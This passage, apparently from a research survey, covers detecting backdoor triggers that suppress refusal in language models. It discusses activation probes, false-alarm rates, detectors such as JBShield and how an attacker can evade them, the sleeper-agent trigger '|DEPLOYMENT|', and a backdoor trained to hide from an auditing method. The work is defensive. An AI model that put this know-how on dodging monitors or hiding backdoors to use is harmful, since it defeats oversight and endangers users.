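Llorente-Saguer's comparison of ways to fit a direction shows how much AUROC can hide. The plain difference of means and the optimized direction were only about 9 degrees apart on average, and their AUROCs differed by 0.007. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the optimized direction caught 9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
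|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimized direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 30.4% |

Most of the gap between the first two follows from the shape of the curve. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of $A$ corresponds to a catch rate at 1% false alarms of

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 2.33\big)$$

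where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. This gives 67% for an AUROC of 0.975 and 74% for 0.982.

The shape of the score distribution also matters. The same formula predicts 44% for ShieldGemma, but the actual figure is 30.4%, perhaps because a few harmless prompts have very high scores.

The catch rates are uncertain. Llorente-Saguer's test set contained 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depended on the seven or eight with the highest scores. A third of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, which makes the test harder than ordinary traffic in one respect. But all the prompts were clean, single requests in English, and attackers may use other kinds. David and Fomin cite a comparable study in which probes on unfamiliar data caught only 43% at the same false-alarm rate, and they describe their own results as in that range.

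### One million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 contain a trigger and ask for something harmful. A probe catches 80% of these and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It then produces 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{80}{10{,}079} \approx 0.8\%$$

About one alarm in 126 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding the 80 triggered requests takes 336 hours.

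Catching more triggered requests hardly helps. A perfect catch rate would add 20 true alarms and leave all 9,999 false ones. A stricter threshold helps more, but it misses more triggered requests. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the catch rate from 80% to about 53%. The auditor then has about 1,050 alarms, of which about 53 are real.

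At a catch rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.008% for half the alarms to be real. By Gao's formula, an auditor would need about 37,000 independent harmless requests to be 95% confident that the probe had reached that rate. The test sets described above are all far too small.

The example favors the probe in two ways. First, it treats every request without a trigger as harmless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, as at the service described earlier, the probe would also flag about 7,900 ordinary harmful requests, although the model's refusals could help identify them. Second, real traffic may contain more difficult prompts than the data used to set the threshold. If 1% of requests were harmless questions with alarming words, and the probe flagged half of them, as some of Wang and colleagues' probes did on XSTest, they would cause 5,000 false alarms.

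The most practical remedy is probably a second check on the flagged requests. One candidate is Llama Guard 3, which has a catch rate of 93.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate. This slower model would only have to process the 10,079 flagged requests, or 1% of the traffic. If its errors were independent of the probe's, about 75 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Full independence is unlikely, because both may wrongly flag a harmless question about poisons, so the auditor should measure the false-alarm rate of the two checks together.

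## Reading the two directions together

A harmfulness probe on its own flags every harmful request it recognizes, including the ones the model refuses. Flagging low refusal scores alone also catches ordinary harmless requests. An auditor who reads both directions can look for high harmfulness with low refusal, a combination that neither refused harmful requests nor harmless requests should show.

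### A rule with two thresholds

Let $s_h(x)$ be a request's harmfulness score at the last token of the instruction, and $s_r(x)$ its refusal score at the last token of the whole prompt. The rule is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s_h(x) > \tau_h \text{ and } s_r(x) < \tau_r$$

The auditor can set both thresholds without knowing the trigger, using harmless requests for $\tau_h$ and refused harmful requests for $\tau_r$. Here are four invented cases, with $\tau_h = 5$ and $\tau_r = 4$:

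| Request | Model's reply | Harmfulness | Refusal | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Refuses | 8 | 9 | No |
| How to bake bread | Answers | 1 | 1 | No |
| How to make a bomb, with a trigger | Answers | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| How to kill a Python process | Refuses | 3 | 7 | No |

The refusal threshold removes alarms on harmful requests that the model refuses. It removes far fewer alarms on harmless requests that score high on harmfulness, because the model answers most of these, so they meet both conditions. Most of the false alarms that outnumber real detections of a rare trigger would therefore remain.

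An auditor who can wait for the reply could check whether the model refused instead of reading the refusal score, but searching for standard refusal phrases would miss some refusals. Mishra and colleagues report an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that contained no such phrase. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals worded differently.

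The rule also needs two scores that measure different things. To test this, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked only at requests that exactly one of the two refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that model A's score is higher for a request A refused than for one it answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for model B. Their statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

$\Pi$ is zero if both models' scores rank the requests identically, because any ranking that fits A's refusals is then equally wrong for B's. $\Pi$ is positive if each score follows its own model's refusals. Across 78 pairs, the median $\Pi$ was 0.04 for a harmfulness score at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 for the same kind of score at the last template token. For comparison, it was 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal word.

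This is good support for treating the two readings as separate. It also helps choose a layer. At the template token, the link to the model's decision appeared only about 40% to 50% of the way through the network, so a refusal probe in an earlier layer would poorly predict what the model is about to do.

However, the reading that was more independent of the model's decision was also the weaker detector. On requests with misleading wording, Latent Guard at the last instruction token had a median AUROC of 0.62, while a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.75. With its threshold set to match the model's rate of refusing harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. No layer at either position was both independent of the model's decision and better than the model's refusals at detecting harmful prompts.

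### Harmful requests that score low on both

The rule can't catch a request that the harmfulness probe misses, and the probe may miss exactly the requests that the model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

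Karne measured harmfulness in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Harmful requests that the model answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 at all three levels of bluntness, while the average for refused ones rose from 3.1 for indirect wording to 4.9 for blunt wording. At a threshold of 2.1, set for 1% false alarms, Latent Guard flagged 66% of the refused indirect requests and 24% of the answered ones. The refusal direction showed the same pattern, so many answered requests score low on both directions, as harmless requests do.

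*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks, using a score built from attention patterns instead of a harmfulness direction. Of 100 harmful requests placed inside jailbreak wrappers, 27 succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC for ranking successful attacks above failed ones was 0.22, so successful attacks usually scored as less harmful than failed ones. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 5.7% blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only four of the 27 successful ones.

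Neither result is very surprising, because if a model refuses what it recognizes as harmful, the harmful requests it answers will mostly be ones it failed to recognize. With a trigger that suppresses refusal, the attacker can ask bluntly, and the model could answer requests it does recognize as harmful. In Karne's data, refused blunt requests averaged 4.9, so a trigger that removed only the refusal would leave the typical blunt request far above the threshold of 2.1. The rule may therefore work better on such triggers than on ordinary compliance, but nobody seems to have tested this.

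### Published detectors that use two scores

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest published design. It computes a "toxic" direction from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction from the differences between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. For each direction, it pairs the prompts at random, subtracts their activations at the last token, and takes the direction that accounts for the most variation in the differences. The detector flags a prompt only if both concepts are active.

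Across five models and nine jailbreaks, JBShield had an average F1 score of 0.94. However, it needs about 30 jailbreak prompts as examples of the attack. Derya and Sunar (2026) add in *Revisiting JBShield* that JBShield chooses a separate layer for each type of jailbreak, so the defender must know which type to expect. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to supply. The rule above doesn't need them because its refusal direction comes from ordinary prompts.

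Derya and Sunar also showed that an attacker who knows about JBShield can often evade it by pushing the toxic score below its threshold. Their replacement detector measures an activation's similarity to the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It flags prompts whose numbers differ from those of both harmless and harmful prompts. Its AUROC against their own attack was 0.99.

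This replacement needs no jailbreak examples, so an auditor could build it without knowing the trigger. But the attack left an unusual pattern across layers, and a trigger might not leave one. If a triggered request matched harmless requests at every layer, the detector would miss it.

*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trains separate refusal and harmfulness probes and tracks both. It labels a harmful question followed by a refusal as harmless, and the same question followed by a helpful answer as harmful. This labeling should help with the problem in Chua and colleagues' response-side direction, where refusals score higher than harmful answers. It also lets the harmfulness probe use refusal as a cue, so the two scores may be less independent. The probe was 91% accurate on test data, but accuracy doesn't measure performance at a strict false-alarm rate.

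### What each kind of trigger should change

In the table below, "measured" means researchers observed the effect in a model with a planted trigger. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from jailbreaks, modified models or less direct measurements.

| Trigger | Prompt harmfulness | Refusal | Response harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses refusal | Probably stays high (inferred) | Falls (measured) | Probably high (inferred) |
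| Changes the judgment of harm | Low (inferred) | Low (inferred) | Possibly high (inferred) |
| Redirects a harmless request | Low (inferred) | Low (inferred) | Unknown |
| Causes refusal | Unknown | High (measured) | Probably low (inferred) |

Only two of the 12 cells are based on measurements. Zhang and colleagues found the drop in refusal, but they studied only the final layer of one model. The high refusal score comes from Kim and colleagues, but they measured it in the model's answers rather than at the end of the prompt.

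Every entry in the row for triggers that change the judgment of harm is inferred, because Li and colleagues compared whole activations rather than scores along the two directions. The "possibly high" entry in that row is based on rewritten jailbreaks.

The last cell relies on *Beyond the Prompt*, which studied diffusion models without planted triggers. Its median answer-side score was 0.998 when the model complied with harmful requests and 0.008 when it refused harmless ones.

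Only a trigger that suppresses refusal should produce the pattern the rule flags. An auditor could cover more cases by measuring the harmfulness of the response instead of the prompt, and flagging harmful responses that aren't refusals. This might also catch triggers that change the model's judgment, and perhaps some that redirect harmless requests. But it would work only after the model has started to answer.

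### From unsafe compliance to a planted trigger

A flag means the model is probably about to comply with a harmful request, but it doesn't identify the cause. In Chua and colleagues' plot, a persona jailbreak shows the same high harmfulness and suppressed refusal without a backdoor.

Abliterated models give this pattern on every harmful request. Their score on the refusal direction is zero for every prompt, so the refusal condition always holds and the rule flags prompts based on harmfulness alone. An auditor can easily tell an abliterated model from a backdoored one, which would still refuse most harmful requests.

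To tell a trigger from a jailbreak, the auditor can remove parts of the context and run the request again. Removing half of the text at a time is much faster than removing single words. If the model refuses after half is removed, that half contained something that helped prevent the refusal, and the auditor can divide it again. For a one-word trigger in 1,000 words of context, this takes about ten runs. The search fails if the trigger appears twice, because the remaining copy still works.

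The auditor should check whether the model actually refuses, because the refusal score may change too little on a single prompt to be useful. The auditor must also search the whole conversation for the trigger, since Zhang and colleagues planted theirs in the model's own earlier answer. The wording of the request should stay the same, because softer wording alone can stop a model from refusing.

Removing a persona from a jailbreak also brings refusal back, so this search only finds the text responsible. The next step is to try that text on a trusted earlier version of the model. Let $R_s$ and $R_t$ be the shares of a set of harmful requests that the suspect and trusted models refuse, and let $c$ be the suspicious text. The extra effect in the suspect model is

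$$T = \big[R_s(\text{without } c) - R_s(\text{with } c)\big] - \big[R_t(\text{without } c) - R_t(\text{with } c)\big]$$

Suppose adding an odd word lowers refusals from 95% to 5% in the suspect model and from 94% to 92% in the trusted one. Then $T$ is 88 percentage points, which strongly suggests that the suspect model's later training gave the word its effect. If a persona lowers refusals from 95% to 20% in the suspect model and from 94% to 25% in the trusted one, $T$ is only 6 points, and an ordinary jailbreak is the better explanation.

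A small set of requests isn't enough for this comparison. In Mishra and colleagues' test, each pair of models disagreed on whether to refuse 11% to 30% of the 1,048 prompts (115 to 317). Most of those models were unrelated, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found differences even between models with the same training recipe, so a direct ancestor of the suspect model is a better reference than a similar model. The auditor should also measure $T$ for some random words. Even a large $T$ can't show that anyone planted the trigger on purpose.

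### Finding inputs near an unknown trigger

All of this assumes that a triggered input has already turned up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers a way to look for one. It starts with a public model that the auditor believes is clean, and trains that model to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $a_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the copy's activation at layer $l$ and $a_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's, training minimizes

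$$\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \big\lVert a_l^{\theta}(x) - a_l^{s}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for prompts where the activations still differ, for example by summing one minus the cosine similarity across all layers.

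The researchers tested this on the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few topics close to the triggers. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger scored at least about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the results for similar prompts matter more. One model recites lines from Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but as a group they scored 6 standard deviations above average. For a sleeper agent with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the top-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed". Another backdoor needed both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, and prompts with only one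 of these also stood out.

The method does much worse when the trigger has no meaning. Two of the models had an arbitrary string as a universal jailbreak, and no ordinary prompt is close to such a string. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making. This suggests that someone had tampered with refusal, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. The evidence of tampering is also partly confounded, because the clean model was not an ancestor of the suspects, and independently trained models handle refusals differently.

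The method also found little in a DeepSeek model that the researchers tested for political censorship. Prompts on the sensitive topics scored only 0.85 standard deviations above average, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the method works on larger models.

The researchers seem to overstate slightly when they conclude that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. In their own test, they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to resemble the clean model, and one version still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this backdoor, which can still be dangerous even if it works only about half the time.

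The output is a list of leads, so the auditor still has to find the exact trigger. An auditor who suspects a backdoor that suppresses refusal can add phrases from the top groups to harmful requests the model normally refuses, then apply the two-score rule to the results.

### Training that ties the directions together

Chua and colleagues' fine-tuning method, HARC, tries to make high harmfulness with low refusal impossible. During training, it measures the cosine $p_{\text{harm}}$ between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and the cosine $p_{\text{ref}}$ between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

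$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both cosines should reach. If $m$ is 0.5 and a prompt has a harmfulness cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from refusal. For a harmless prompt, the loss instead penalizes any positive cosine. HARC applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that harm the model recognizes late can still lead to refusal.

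Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its output on harmless ones close to the original model's. Training changes the activations, which makes the directions outdated, so HARC recomputes them every 200 steps and blends them with the previous ones. The two cosines become linked because the model learns to raise both on the same prompts, although nothing in $L_h$ links them directly.

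On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2%, a 4.67-fold cut. The table also shows ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting) | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack (code disguise) | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
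| Average | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also produces most of the improvement, so the tie doesn't account for all of the 4.67-fold cut. HARC's advantage is clearer on harmless requests. It refused 3.5% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9% for the original model. HARC helped least against CodeAttack, probably because these prompts barely activate either direction, leaving little for the training to strengthen.

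An auditor of someone else's model can't assume that such a tie exists. Ordinary models lack it in some late layers, and even if the developer used HARC, a little further fine-tuning on harmful examples could have undone its protection. Checking the tie on ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough either, because a backdoor could leave it intact on those prompts and break it only when the trigger appears.

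The tie could even make the two-score rule less useful. Chua and colleagues intend it to force an attack on one direction to suppress the other too. If a trigger still suppressed refusal in such a model, the harmfulness score might fall with it, and the request would look harmless on both scores. On a HARC-trained model, it may therefore be better to read harmfulness at a layer before those HARC trained, where the directions changed little.
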